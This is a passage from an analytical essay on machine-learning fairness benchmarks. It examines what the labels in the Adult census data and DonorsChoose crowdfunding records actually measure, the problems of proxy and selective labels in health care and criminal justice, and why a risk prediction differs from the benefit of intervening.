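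Newer census data have the same limitation. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) uses records of about 251,000 people in California and suggests that predicting whether their income exceeds $50,000 can help lenders determine credit risk. The records contain no lending decisions, so the researchers simulated the biased decisions their method was meant to learn from.

**Hiring and pay.** Barach proposes a way to audit software that screens job applicants, and treats an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance a candidate. The audit changes a person's sex, race and age group to those of the advantaged groups, scores the person again and flags any change in the outcome. This can show how a scoring model uses these characteristics, whatever the label means, but it is much weaker evidence about hiring. Becker's selection rule kept only people who were already working, so the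 data exclude anyone whom every employer had turned away. Barach's "merit" features are education, weekly hours and type of employer, and the last two describe a job the person already has.

The label is closer to a decision about pay, since employers decide what to pay people. But Adult doesn't identify the employer or give an hourly wage, and the income figure may include money from other sources. The related Census-Income table, which comes from the same survey, has more information for studying pay, including hourly wage, industry, union membership and size of employer.

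*A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) and *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) both reverse Adult's label, making low income the positive class. In the 2020 paper's hypothetical social security programme, people are eligible if they earn less than $50,000, and the model should find half of those eligible, with equal recall for men and women.

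The high threshold is especially awkward here. About 76% of the people in Adult would qualify, including 89% of the women, so finding half of them means selecting more than 18,000 people. The label doesn't distinguish someone on $5,000 from someone on $49,000, although an agency with a limited budget would presumably want to help the first person sooner. Becker's rule also excluded people with no work or almost no income, many of whom such a programme would help first.

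Reversing the label also changes which mistakes do harm. If a model wrongly predicts that a woman with an income of $60,000 is below the threshold, a lender using the prediction would refuse her a loan, while the agency would offer her help she doesn't need. If the model places a woman with an income of $20,000 above the threshold, she might get a loan she can't repay or miss out on help. The moral meaning of a recall gap on Adult therefore depends on which label the researcher treated as positive and what would happen to the people selected.

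### The best case for the label

There is still a good argument for using Adult. Much of people's income reflects employers' decisions about whom to hire, whom to promote and how much to pay. The gap between the 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women who earn more than $50,000 is a fact about American society. The data also preserves the links between sex and occupation, marital status and working hours, which are what make fairness difficult. A bank or employer would have little reason to try a method that can't reduce a model's gaps on such data.

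Each label results from many decisions by many people. A woman may earn less than $50,000 because her employer pays her less than a man in the same job, because she was passed over for promotion, or because she works part-time to look after children. Each of these would call for a different response, often from a different person, but the label is the same in all three cases. Changing a model's predictions wouldn't correct any of them. Adult can help researchers learn how a method behaves when the inequalities between groups are realistic, but a smaller gap between groups on Adult isn't evidence that anyone would get fairer pay or fairer loans.

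Ding and colleagues make a similar distinction about the census tasks they built to replace Adult. They intend the tasks for comparing methods, studying how fairness measures relate to each other, and testing whether a method that works in one place or year also works in another. They don't intend them for measuring inequality, and they advise against basing studies of inequality or demographic change on these datasets alone.

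Their five tasks fit that purpose. Besides income, the labels record whether someone has a job, has public health insurance, lived at the same address a year earlier, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. Public insurance comes closest to an organisation's decision, but its label records only who was covered, not who applied and was refused. Ding and colleagues also caution that some groups have very few members in some states, and that testing a method on so few people may give only the illusion of "checking a box" for fairness.

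## What do the DonorsChoose labels record, and who made the decisions behind them?

What happens to a DonorsChoose project depends on choices by a teacher, a volunteer, donors and sometimes a company, whereas nobody accepted or refused the people in Adult. A researcher who turns the DonorsChoose records into a benchmark has to pick whose choices the label will record.

### From request to funding

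A request starts with a teacher, according to *Auto-Screening Project Proposals at DonorsChoose.org* (Guthrie, Mao-Jones and colleagues, 2014), a student report written with data from the organisation. Anyone who spent at least 75% of their time working directly with students could register, including librarians and school nurses. Teachers chose what to ask for and how to describe it, though a points system limited the size of their requests until they had some successes. The public data include the items, prices and text of requests, but not what teachers needed and didn't ask for.

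DonorsChoose then checked the request. Software verified the items with the vendors, staff looked into unusual ones such as museum tickets, and a group of about 50 volunteers read every proposal, spending up to eight minutes on each. The volunteers saw the text and the list of items, but to treat all proposals fairly, DonorsChoose withheld the school's location and other details unless the teacher mentioned them. About 82% of proposals passed the first time. The rest went back to their teachers with suggestions, and 97% of all proposals eventually passed.

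Volunteers also corrected spelling, removed names and web links, and typically wrote the project's short description by pasting together excerpts from the teacher's text. A model that uses this description is therefore using text partly shaped by a volunteer. The tables in DSSG's student assignment cover only projects that reached the site, so they omit proposals that volunteers never approved.

Donors can filter live projects by place, subject and type of resource, or sort them by criteria such as the lowest cost to complete or the highest economic need. When Mota, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) studied the site for *On the Desiderata for Online Altruism*, DonorsChoose had set it to list the "most urgent" projects first unless a donor changed the order. The public data record each gift but not the pages a donor saw or the projects a donor passed over, so they can't show whether a project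 failed because donors disliked it or because they never saw it.

Some donors reach a project through a link the teacher shared with friends and parents, rather than by searching. DonorsChoose tracks the gifts made through these links. The donations table also marks gifts from other teachers, gifts in someone's honour and gifts paid for with a company's gift card.

Companies and foundations strongly influence which projects succeed. The projects table has one column for offers in which a corporate partner pays half the cost and another for offers that add $100. Partners also hold "flash funding" events, in which they pay for every open project in a state or region. Keppler and co-authors (2022) report in *Crowdfunding the Front Lines* that DonorsChoose relies heavily on such partners to get about 70% of projects funded. They knew about the events through their relationship with the organisation,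 and DSSG's list of fields has no column for them. A project can therefore succeed because it was open on the day of an event, which a model given only the information available when the teacher posted the project cannot predict.

If a project reaches its target, DonorsChoose buys the items and ships them to the school. If it expires first, the school gets nothing and the donors redirect their money to other projects. A project expires because too few people chose it in time, not because someone decided to reject it the way a lender rejects an applicant.

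### "Exciting", "not funded" and "approved"

The best-known label comes from the 2014 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition that ran that year on Kaggle. Its rules defined an "exciting" project as one that met all of these conditions:

- It was fully funded.
- At least one donor came through the teacher.
- An above-average share of donors left an original message.
- At least one donation was "green", meaning that the donor paid by card, PayPal, Amazon or cheque.
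- It had at least one of the following: three or more donors who had not come through the teacher; one such donor who gave more than $100; or a gift from a "thoughtful donor", someone on DonorsChoose's short list of experienced and choosy givers.

Most of these conditions have their own column in the competition's outcomes table. *ML Plan*, a student project, discards five of the columns, partly because so many values are missing.

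The definition is demanding enough that if one stranger quietly paid the whole cost of a set of novels, the pupils would get their books but the project wouldn't count as exciting. Only 5.91% of the 619,327 projects in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) have the positive label. That figure is hard to interpret because the first exciting project dates from 14 April 2010, years after the first requests. Kuijer (2014), who entered the competition, noticed this and described his entry in *Predicting school funding requests that deserve an A+*. Leaving out the earlier projects raises the share to about 9%. DonorsChoose presumably hadn't yet collected some of the information the definition needs. If so, many projects have the negative label because of gaps in the records, regardless of how enthusiastic their donors were.

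Excitement also seems to depend on how involved the teacher is with the site. DataRobot, a software company whose team came second out of 473, found that teachers who gave money to exciting projects were more likely to post exciting ones themselves. The donations teachers had made predicted excitement better than the donations they had received. But the team's best model had an AUC of only 0.685. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen exciting project above a randomly chosen unexciting one, so guessing would score 0.5.

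The label "not fully funded within four months" is easier to understand, since it means the class didn't get what its teacher asked for. In the data that Lamba and colleagues used, 24% of projects had this label, while Mota and colleagues found that about 30% of projects failed each year between 2002 and 2016. The rate depends on the requests themselves, how much money donors give through the site, and how many teachers are asking. It also depends on how teachers divide their requests. DonorsChoose advises them to split large requests into smaller ones, which are more likely to succeed, so the same $900 request might appear as one failed project or as three $300 projects, two of them funded. A project that fell $10 short gets the same label as one that received nothing, although researchers could tell them apart using the donations table.

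Entrants in a later Kaggle competition, in 2018, had to predict whether DonorsChoose's screeners would approve a proposal. Of the three labels, approval is the closest to a decision, because an identifiable person applied written criteria to each case. But the records of these decisions can be misleading. Guthrie and colleagues studied 777,014 proposals from an earlier period and found that the system overwrote the previous version each time a teacher submitted a revision. Volunteers had sent back about 18% of proposals, but the data showed only about 3% as rejected. A proposal that passed on its fifth attempt looked the same as one that passed on its first. Proposals still waiting for a volunteer also counted as "not approved" until someone read them. The 2018 data may not have these faults, but anyone using an approval label needs to know which version of the proposal it describes.

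Approval is also easy to confuse with funding. Zhang and Zhang's *Binary Classification for Teacher Donor's Project* predicts approval, but its stated aim is to improve teachers' chances of being funded. Approval only gets a project onto the site, where roughly three in ten projects still don't get funded.

DonorsChoose had a use in mind for two of these labels. It wanted to identify exciting projects early so it could recommend them to donors. Its head of data science also suggested the screening tool to Guthrie and colleagues as a way to save volunteers' time. Lamba and colleagues chose their label, failure to reach full funding, without such a request from DonorsChoose.

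### Do poorer schools get less?

Most fairness papers that use DonorsChoose compare schools by poverty level, but whether projects from poorer schools do worse depends on what one counts.

DonorsChoose's *The Odds Are In Your Favor*, a blog post that appears to date from early 2014, reported that projects from the highest-poverty schools were 7 percentage points more likely than average to be fully funded. The figure covers the site's first 13 years. Because these schools post well over half of all projects, they raise the average themselves, so their lead over other schools must be larger than 7 points. If they post 56% of projects, as Mota and colleagues report, the lead is about 16 points. With an overall success rate of 70%, roughly 77% of projects from the highest-poverty schools and 61% of the rest would be fully funded.

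Mota and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion, that donations often perpetuate existing inequalities in school funding. They matched DonorsChoose projects from 2002 to 2016 to 1,489 school districts and sorted the districts into ten bands by the share of students from low-income families. Success rates were between 69% and 76% in every band, and slightly lower in poorer districts. But poorer districts requested and received less money per student. Wealthier districts also got a much larger share of their donations through teachers' own links, perhaps because their teachers know more people with money to give.

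These findings don't necessarily contradict the blog post. A district can contain both rich and poor schools, so averaging over districts may hide an advantage that poor schools have within them. Dollars per student also differs from the success rate, because a large district whose teachers post few requests will receive little per student even if donors fund every one. The pattern also doesn't hold for the wealthiest districts, where at most 10% of students are poor. They received less per student than the poorest districts, so "perpetuate" fairly describes much of the range but not all of it.

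A study by Sarah Wolff and Deven Carlson (2021) of more than 220,000 requests from the 2015–16 school year helps to explain why the measures give different results. As Sparks (2021) reports in *Teachers Use Crowdsourcing for Education Triage, Not Extras*, teachers in high-poverty schools posted more requests than those in wealthier schools and got them fully funded more often. But donors were more likely to support an expensive request, such as $1,000 of technology, if it came from a wealthy school. Requests for maths and reading materials were also about 24 percentage points more common from schools with mostly poor pupils, or with only Black or Latino pupils, than from wealthier or all-white schools. After allowing for cost, donors were less willing to pay for these materials than for science, the arts or extracurricular activities.

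Sources also disagree about who sets the poverty level. Nemoto and Jain (2020), in *A Pitfall of Learning from User-generated Data*, argue that teachers choose it and have an incentive to exaggerate. According to Mota and colleagues, DonorsChoose calculates it from the share of low-income students at the school, which would leave teachers no room to exaggerate. When Nemoto and Jain compared the poverty column with census estimates, only 3.24% of the projects marked "highest poverty" belonged in that category. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, because the two sources count different children. The census figures cover children below the poverty line, whereas the DonorsChoose levels are based on those who qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. In 2014–15, a family of four could qualify with an income of up to about $44,000, or 185% of the poverty line. Nemoto and Jain's figures also describe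 whole districts, and they started the highest category at 75% instead of DonorsChoose's 65%.

### How the page changes the outcome

Mota and colleagues also tested whether the design of the site affects which schools get money. They built a working copy of DonorsChoose that showed the real projects open at the time, and recruited 150 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant had a virtual budget of $100 to donate. Participants kept one cent for every dollar they didn't donate, and the researchers made a real donation of one cent for every dollar they did.

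The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 50. One group saw the normal site, where a school's poverty level appears only on the project's page. Another saw the poverty level in the search results. The third saw search results that started with the projects of highest economic need instead of the most urgent.

| Version of the site | Donations | Virtual dollars given | Share of donations to highest-poverty schools |
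|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 115 | $3,885 | 18% |
| Poverty level shown in the list | 135 | $4,385 | 52% |
| Highest economic need listed first | 95 | $4,295 | 82% |

Both changes had a statistically significant effect, and neither stopped anyone from choosing a different project. Only about 4% of participants in the last group changed the order of the list. The new order also seems to have affected donations without people noticing. When the list showed poverty levels, 57% of participants said school poverty had influenced their choices, compared with 32% on the normal site. When only the order changed, the answers were about the same as on the normal site, even though donations shifted the most.

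The exact percentages would probably be different for real donors. Highest-poverty schools post about 56% of projects, and if real donors sent them only 18% of donations, their projects would presumably fail far more often than they do, unless corporate partners made up the difference. The groups were also small, and people using the same version at the same time may have seen the same few projects at the top of the list. But the differences are large enough to suggest that the funding label partly records DonorsChoose's choice of default order. If the site changed that order, a model trained on the old outcomes could mispredict which schools' projects are likely to fail.

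### What fairness researchers asked the data to do

Papers on fairness have used these records for quite different tasks, even when they compare the same groups of schools.

Lamba and colleagues described a hypothetical programme to help 1,000 projects in two months, perhaps with "a review and consultation". *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) assumes the same programme. DonorsChoose was not a partner in either case.

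Other versions of the task assume a different capacity. DSSG's student assignment supposes that DonorsChoose hires a "digital content expert" who can review 10% of each day's projects, while its worked example allows for 50 projects a month. Guthrie and colleagues report that teachers submitted nearly 150,000 proposals in the first nine months of 2014. At that rate, 1,000 projects in two months would be about 3% of proposals, and 50 a month would be about 0.3%. Precision at k depends on k, so a model's score on this task partly reflects an invented review capacity.

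*Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* uses the "exciting" label and imagines a model that ranks projects for potential donors. Its method builds an ethical rule into the model: if two projects are otherwise identical, the one from the poorer school must never get the lower score. The same goes for a project that reaches more students. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature,

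score = c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c₂₈(x₂₈)

and the constraint forces the curves for poverty level and number of students never to slope downwards. Adding the constraint left the AUC unchanged at 0.746. (The test set was a random sample of the projects, so this isn't comparable with DataRobot's score on later ones.) But the rule applies only when everything else is equal. If poorer schools tend to ask for more expensive items and the model marks those down, their projects can still end up lower in the ranking.

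In *ABCinML*, Almuzaini, Pennock and colleagues (2022) predict which projects will be funded, with "funded" as the positive label. They used 612,262 projects from 2005 to 2013 because the data include dates, unlike most fairness benchmarks. Their method retrains a model every month and tries to correct unfairness before it appears by forecasting how many projects from each group will be funded the next month.

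| Paper | Positive label | Sensitive attribute | Imagined use | What counts as unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamba and colleagues | Not fully funded within four months | School poverty level | Advice for 1,000 projects in two months | Unequal recall, in either direction |
| *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* | "Exciting" | School poverty level, in four bands | Ranking projects for donors | A lower score for a poorer school, other things equal; lower selection or recall for poorer schools |
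| Almuzaini and colleagues | Fully funded | School poverty level | Predicting which projects donors will fund | Unequal selection, recall or false positive rates, in either direction |

Reversing the label changes what the fairness measures mean. For Lamba and colleagues, recall is the share of failing projects that the model flags. For Almuzaini and colleagues, the false positive rate is the share of failing projects that the model expects to succeed, which is one minus Lamba and colleagues' recall. Equal opportunity requires equal recall across groups, so meeting it on one label is the same as having equal false positive rates on the other. In Almuzaini and colleagues' results, a model with no fairness adjustment had an average gap of 31.8 percentage points in recall and 24.8 in false positive rate. It would therefore look somewhat fairer by Lamba and colleagues' standard than by equal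 opportunity on Almuzaini and colleagues' label.

The same predictions can seem to favour either group, depending on how DonorsChoose uses them. Suppose that a model predicts every outcome correctly and that, as estimated from DonorsChoose's blog post, 77% of projects from the highest-poverty schools succeed, compared with 61% of the others. If DonorsChoose promoted the projects predicted to succeed, the share promoted would be 16 points higher for the poorest schools. If it instead offered help to the projects predicted to fail, it would help 23% of projects from the poorest schools and 39% of the rest. The model would violate demographic parity in both cases, favouring the poorest schools in the first and disadvantaging them in the second. It would satisfy equal opportunity in both because it makes no errors.

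A fairness method can even work against the group it is supposed to protect. Almuzaini and colleagues build on a pre-processing method called reweighing, which gives each training row the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The method gives more weight to combinations of group and label that are rarer than they would be by chance. Its usual purpose is to raise the weight of successes in a disadvantaged group. With the figures above, however, a funded project from a highest-poverty school would get a weight of 0.70/0.77, or about 0.91, and an unfunded one a weight of 0.30/0.23, or about 1.30. The model would then predict lower chances of funding for projects from the poorest schools than it would without the weights. Almuzaini and colleagues may have grouped the poverty levels differently, so this may not have happened in their experiment. But their data cover many of the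 same years as the blog post, and their measures use the absolute size of a gap, so the scores wouldn't show which schools were ahead.

### What funding is worth, and what DonorsChoose now aims for

All of these labels count every funded project equally, but a project may do more good in some schools than in others. Keppler and co-authors studied test results in Pennsylvania's public schools from 2012–13 to 2017–18. Simply comparing schools that get funding through DonorsChoose with schools that don't would be misleading, because the funded schools typically have lower results to begin with. The researchers therefore used flash funding and matching events that teachers hadn't expected. These events change which projects get funded but not which ones teachers have posted, so they work somewhat like a random boost in funding.

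They estimate that a first funded project, worth about $400, raises between two and nine more students to at least a basic level in each subject where they found an effect. They found effects in all tested subjects in high school, and in science and language arts, but not maths, in the lower grades. Most of the benefit was in low-income schools, and the estimate for the poorest is between four and ten students per project. That is a remarkably large effect for $400, and the estimate for a first project seems to be extrapolated from the effect of a 10% increase in projects, which was at most 0.2 percentage points. The evidence that projects help is stronger than the evidence for how much they help, since two earlier studies of Californian schools also found that funded projects improved test scores. If the benefit is greater in poorer schools, the projects most likely to fail may not be the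 ones where help would do the most good.

DonorsChoose has its own definition of fairness, set out in *Our Equity Focus* (as of April 2025). The organisation gives priority to schools where at least half of the students are Black, Latino, Native American, Pacific Islander or multiracial, and at least half qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. More than half of the teachers using the site work in such schools. DonorsChoose also promises to make sure that teachers of colour receive at least as much funding as white teachers, and that teachers in low-income communities receive at least as much as those in higher-income ones.

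"At least as much" sets a minimum, so a lead for poorer schools would satisfy the policy but would count as bias under Almuzaini and colleagues' measures. The policy also concerns the money teachers receive, not the success rate of projects. Researchers could check part of it with the 2014 tables by adding up what each teacher received and using the school's national ID number to look up its students' race. They couldn't check the commitment to teachers of colour, because the tables don't record a teacher's race. More than 265,000 teachers have chosen to share that information with DonorsChoose.

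## What is lost when a recorded outcome is treated as a decision?

To run a programme for struggling DonorsChoose projects, staff would need to know what they could do for a project, what they wanted to achieve, how each project would turn out with and without their help, and how many projects they had time for. These four things make up a decision problem. A benchmark table has only features and one label for each project, so it supplies at most one of the outcomes and none of the other three things.

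Let Y(0) = 1 mean that a project would fail if left alone, and Y(1) = 1 that it would fail even with help. Let x stand for what the staff know about the project. If every rescued project counts the same and the programme has k places, the staff should fill them with the projects for which this difference is largest:

benefit(x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | x) − P(Y(1) = 1 | x)

The first term is the project's risk, which researchers can try to estimate by training a model on the funding label. The second term describes a programme that never existed, so the dataset doesn't record it.

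| Part of the decision | Adult | DonorsChoose |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | None | Gifts and matching offers, but not the imagined help |
| Aim | Left to the researcher | Left to the researcher |
| Outcomes | Income, with no loan, job offer or benefit attached | Funded or not, without the imagined help |
| Capacity | Left to the researcher | Left to the researcher, who picks k |

Some decisions need only a prediction. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) discusses Kleinberg and co-authors' example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the rain, and everyone knows what an umbrella does, so a good forecast is enough to decide. Kleinberg and co-authors believe that such problems are common in public policy. Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for systems that use predictions to make decisions about people,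 and found none in which a prediction alone would identify the best intervention.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains that which outcome matters also depends on the kind of decision. An organisation that helps people at high risk needs to know what would happen to them without help, whereas a lender or judge deciding whether to grant an opportunity needs to know what would happen if the person received it. A researcher who treats Adult as a loan dataset in one paper and a welfare dataset in another therefore needs a different outcome each time, and Adult records neither.

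### When the label is a proxy

The best-documented case of a misleading label comes from American health care. Health systems used a commercial risk score to choose patients for a programme that gave extra care to people with complex health needs, but the score predicted what patients' care would cost. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether those above the 55th would benefit.

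*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that Black patients in the very-high-risk category had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients in that category. Because of unequal access to care, health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, and a model trained to predict spending learned that difference. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

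An ordinary fairness benchmark could easily have missed this bias, because it would have compared errors on the cost label, and the model predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label to include the number of chronic illnesses a patient would probably have in the following year, the measured bias fell by 84%, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. Pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing would not have led a researcher to this solution, because they all start after someone has chosen the label. The new label is still a proxy, since a patient with many illnesses may gain less from extra care than one with fewer.

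A biased proxy can also make extra information harmful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) considers a model that predicts arrests because nobody can observe all crimes. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood has little effect on criminal behaviour, adding it to the model improves the prediction of arrests and worsens the prediction of crime.

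Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose that, among people who are alike on the other features, a new feature is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. If the model's prediction is linear in that feature, leaving it out reduces the average squared error on the true outcome. When the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include more information still holds. A researcher who has only the proxy can't tell which case applies, because the model that includes the feature will score better on the benchmark in both.

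In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) deliberately corrupted the labels of 15 datasets and trained 22 kinds of model on them. In their main test of biased errors, they changed labels in one subgroup at a rate of 30%, or only about 7% of all the labels in a typical dataset. The gaps between groups widened across models. For one neural network, they widened substantially on two of the census tasks, income and public health insurance, while the AUC hardly changed, so checking only predictive performance would have revealed almost none of this effect.

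Corrupted labels also hurt fairness methods. Exponentiated gradient held up best of the three that Jackson and colleagues tested, but its AUC was about 24% lower than a good boosted-tree model's even before they corrupted the labels. Part of that difference may be due to its yes-or-no outputs, since AUC rewards a fine-grained ranking. A related method that searches a grid of penalties did worse, with its gap in recall growing by 169% when it was trained to satisfy equalized odds.

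Jackson and colleagues could measure the damage because they had the labels from before the corruption. Some of Adult's income labels may be wrong, but researchers using the dataset have no cleaner labels to check them against.

### Testing for the wrong target

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test for models whose true target nobody can observe. Discriminant validity, a term from psychology, means that a measure doesn't capture something it shouldn't. A depression questionnaire lacks it if the answers reveal anxiety just as well. The test checks whether a model's scores predict acceptable proxies for the target better than they predict an outcome that should play no part, such as race.

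The test first rescales the scores separately for each outcome to give the best available probabilities of that outcome. It then compares the prediction errors person by person. A model passes if the errors for the forbidden outcome are reliably larger. A failure is inconclusive because the model may be predicting the wrong outcome or the sample may be too small to show a difference.

Coston tried this on law school records, with a logistic regression that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was the best predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of students.

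That 91% is less striking than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data were white. A model that gave every student a 93% chance of being white would have an error of 0.07 for each white student on the logarithmic scale Coston used, compared with 0.69 for an outcome that divides the students in half. Race could therefore be the best predicted outcome for most students even if the scores contained no information about it. The AUC doesn't depend on how common each outcome is, and it shows that the model did sort students by race better than by success. It was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome the model was trained on.

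Coston also tested a fairness method that trains a model against an "adversary", a second model trained to predict race from the first one's internal description of each student. This reduced the correlation between the scores and race from 0.39 to 0.10, which was lower than the scores' correlation with any of the three measures of success. The model still failed the test, but this result is harder to interpret because the small number of non-white students may explain it better than any remaining information about race.

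On COMPAS, the test did not show that the risk scores predicted re-arrest better than they predicted whether a defendant was under 25, or whether the defendant was Black. The result for race narrowly missed the cut-off, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston treats both results as inconclusive. Even a clear pass would not have shown whether re-arrest is a good proxy for crime.

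### Outcomes that nobody could record

*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a critique by computer scientists and criminal-justice researchers, gives several reasons to doubt arrests as a proxy. Police find more crime where they patrol more, so the difference between offending and arrest varies with race. The COMPAS data also count arrests over two years, including some after the defendant's case had closed, but a judge deciding on bail is concerned with the period before trial. Developers often describe another common label, failure to appear in court, as "flight risk", but it includes people who missed a hearing because of work or transport.

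Even with a better label, the data would have no outcome for defendants whom judges detained, because only released defendants can be re-arrested. This gap is known as selective labels.

Suppose judges release 80 of 100 defendants in one group and 40 of 100 in another, and police re-arrest 20 of the released defendants in each group. The recorded re-arrest rates among those released are 25% and 50%. If the judges had released everyone, the first group's rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 40%, depending on how many of the 20 detained people would have been re-arrested. The second group's could have been anywhere from 20% to 80%, so it might be about three times the first group's recorded 25%, or no higher. A fairness method that equalises recall among released defendants may still leave a large gap among all defendants, the people the judge has to decide about.

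Researchers often estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with similar records. Guerdan and colleagues explain that this assumption can fail when judges act on information the data leave out. For example, a relative may have promised in court to drive the defendant to the next hearing. If such promises made judges more likely to release defendants and also made re-arrest less likely, the released defendants are safer than their records imply, and the detained ones more dangerous.

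Lending and hiring data have the same gap. Wang and colleagues mention Upstart, a lender that knows about defaults only among people who received loans, and HireVue, which trains its hiring models on people its clients have already hired.

Selective labels are less of a problem in Adult and DonorsChoose, at least for the tasks researchers usually set. No earlier decision determined whose income the Census Bureau recorded, and DonorsChoose eventually posts nearly all proposals. But Adult would be a worse record of loans than a real lender's files, because it contains no repayment data.

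### Who is at risk, and who would gain from help?

An organisation with a complete set of accurate labels can still choose the wrong people to help. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student whom a model correctly identifies as likely to leave school. If the student's family is moving to another city, tutoring won't change that. A lower-risk student who is struggling with the work may gain much more from it.

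The difference can be large enough to reverse the conclusion about a fairness method. Suppose that 200 projects, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, compete for 100 places in an advice programme. Without advice, 80% of the A projects would fail. Advice would reduce this only to 75%, because most of them ask for expensive equipment and better wording doesn't help much. Of the B projects, 50% would fail without advice, but their usual weakness is a vague description, which an adviser can fix, so advice would reduce this to 30%. Assume that the model knows each group's failure rate but can't distinguish between projects within a group.

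| Who gets the 100 places | Precision | Recall in A | Recall in B | Projects rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk: all of A | 0.80 | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Equal recall: 50 from each | 0.65 | 50% | 50% | 12.5 |
| Highest benefit: all of B | 0.50 | 0% | 100% | 20 |

The label records failure without advice, so precision and recall are both calculated from that. If the programme picks by risk, 80 of its 100 projects would have failed without it, but it rescues only 5 of them. Equal recall rescues 2.5 projects from A and 10 from B, two and a half times as many in total. A benchmark has no column for rescued projects, so it would show equal recall lowering precision by 15 points, and a researcher would probably describe this as a trade-off for fairness. The choice that rescues the most projects would look worst, with the lowest precision and as wide a gap in recall as choosing by risk.

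Equal recall isn't always better, though. Suppose instead that advice reduces the failure rate from 80% to 60% in A, and only from 50% to 45% in B. Choosing by risk now rescues 20 projects, equal recall still rescues 12.5, and giving every place to B rescues 5. Every precision and recall figure in the table stays the same. So the same constraint, with the same benchmark scores, rescues 7.5 more projects than choosing by risk in the first case and 7.5 fewer in the second.

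The example also assumes that all rescued projects are worth the same and that funding them takes no money from other projects. Neither is certain. Keppler and co-authors' findings suggest that a funded project does more for students in poor schools, which would be a reason to give those schools' projects more weight. And if donors have a fixed amount to give, an adviser who improves one teacher's request may draw money away from another's. Similarly, Wang and colleagues point out that a company that hires people one at a time, choosing whoever is likely to sell the most, may end up with people who can't work together.

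Past help can distort the risk estimates too. Suppose half of the B projects in the historical records had already received advice. Their recorded failure rate would be 40%, halfway between the 50% rate without advice and the 30% rate with it, and a model trained on those records would underestimate how often they fail without advice. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary training and testing systematically underestimate the risk of the high-risk people who respond best to help. For example, a hospital model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital, because doctors had more often sent such patients to intensive care, where they received better treatment.

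The most direct way to estimate the benefit is to offer help to some projects at random and compare the results. On DonorsChoose, the results would be known within four months, while a lender might wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid. But testing one kind of advice wouldn't show much about other kinds of help, such as a matching grant, which might suit the expensive projects in group A better.

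A single risk label can make it easy to overlook alternatives to detention. Bao and colleagues point out that predicting missed court dates does little to explain why people miss them, and that text reminders, childcare at the court or help with transport might solve the problem without detaining anyone.

### What people do with a prediction

In a benchmark experiment, a prediction above the cut-off counts as a selection, but in court the judge usually has the final say. Bao and colleagues report that many judges ignore risk scores even where reducing the jail population is an explicit goal. Some studies suggest that judges depart from the scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and more often when the recommendation is detention than when it is release. Researchers don't yet know whether these departures widen or narrow the racial gap in detention.

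Local officials also decide what a score means. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which a "high-risk" defendant's predicted probability of re-arrest ranged from 10% to 42%, depending on the tool. The guidelines for the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool, advise against using it to recommend detention, but when Cook County, Illinois, adopted it in 2015, the county recommended detention for defendants with the highest scores.

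People who override a model can make things better or worse. The doctors who reviewed patients above the 55th percentile could draw on what they knew about each patient, including whether extra care was likely to help. They might have corrected some of the bias in the cost-based score or added some of their own, and comparing the scores alone can't show which happened.

Decisions can also change the outcomes a model is meant to predict. A lender that charges someone a higher interest rate because of a predicted default makes the loan harder to repay. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail can make reoffending more likely, so a high risk score may help cause the predicted reoffending.

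Other effects appear only in later data. If a hiring model is poor at assessing one group, its members may stop applying, which leaves the model even fewer examples to learn from. An advice programme on DonorsChoose could have a similar problem if it succeeded. Next year's records would show that the projects it helped had been funded, and a model retrained on them might rate similar projects as safe and stop recommending them for help. A random split of Adult can't show these effects. Splitting DonorsChoose by date shows how funding changed over time, but not how it would have changed if DonorsChoose had acted on the model's predictions.

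Wang and colleagues conclude that organisations should presume it illegitimate to base decisions about individuals on machine-learning predictions of their future, unless the developers can show otherwise. They accept that the alternatives have faults, because written rules can be crude and human judgement is often inconsistent and biased. They also think that how much justification is needed depends on the use. Their argument is strongest for detention, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty, and much weaker for advice that a teacher can ignore.

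### Does a benchmark need to resemble a decision?

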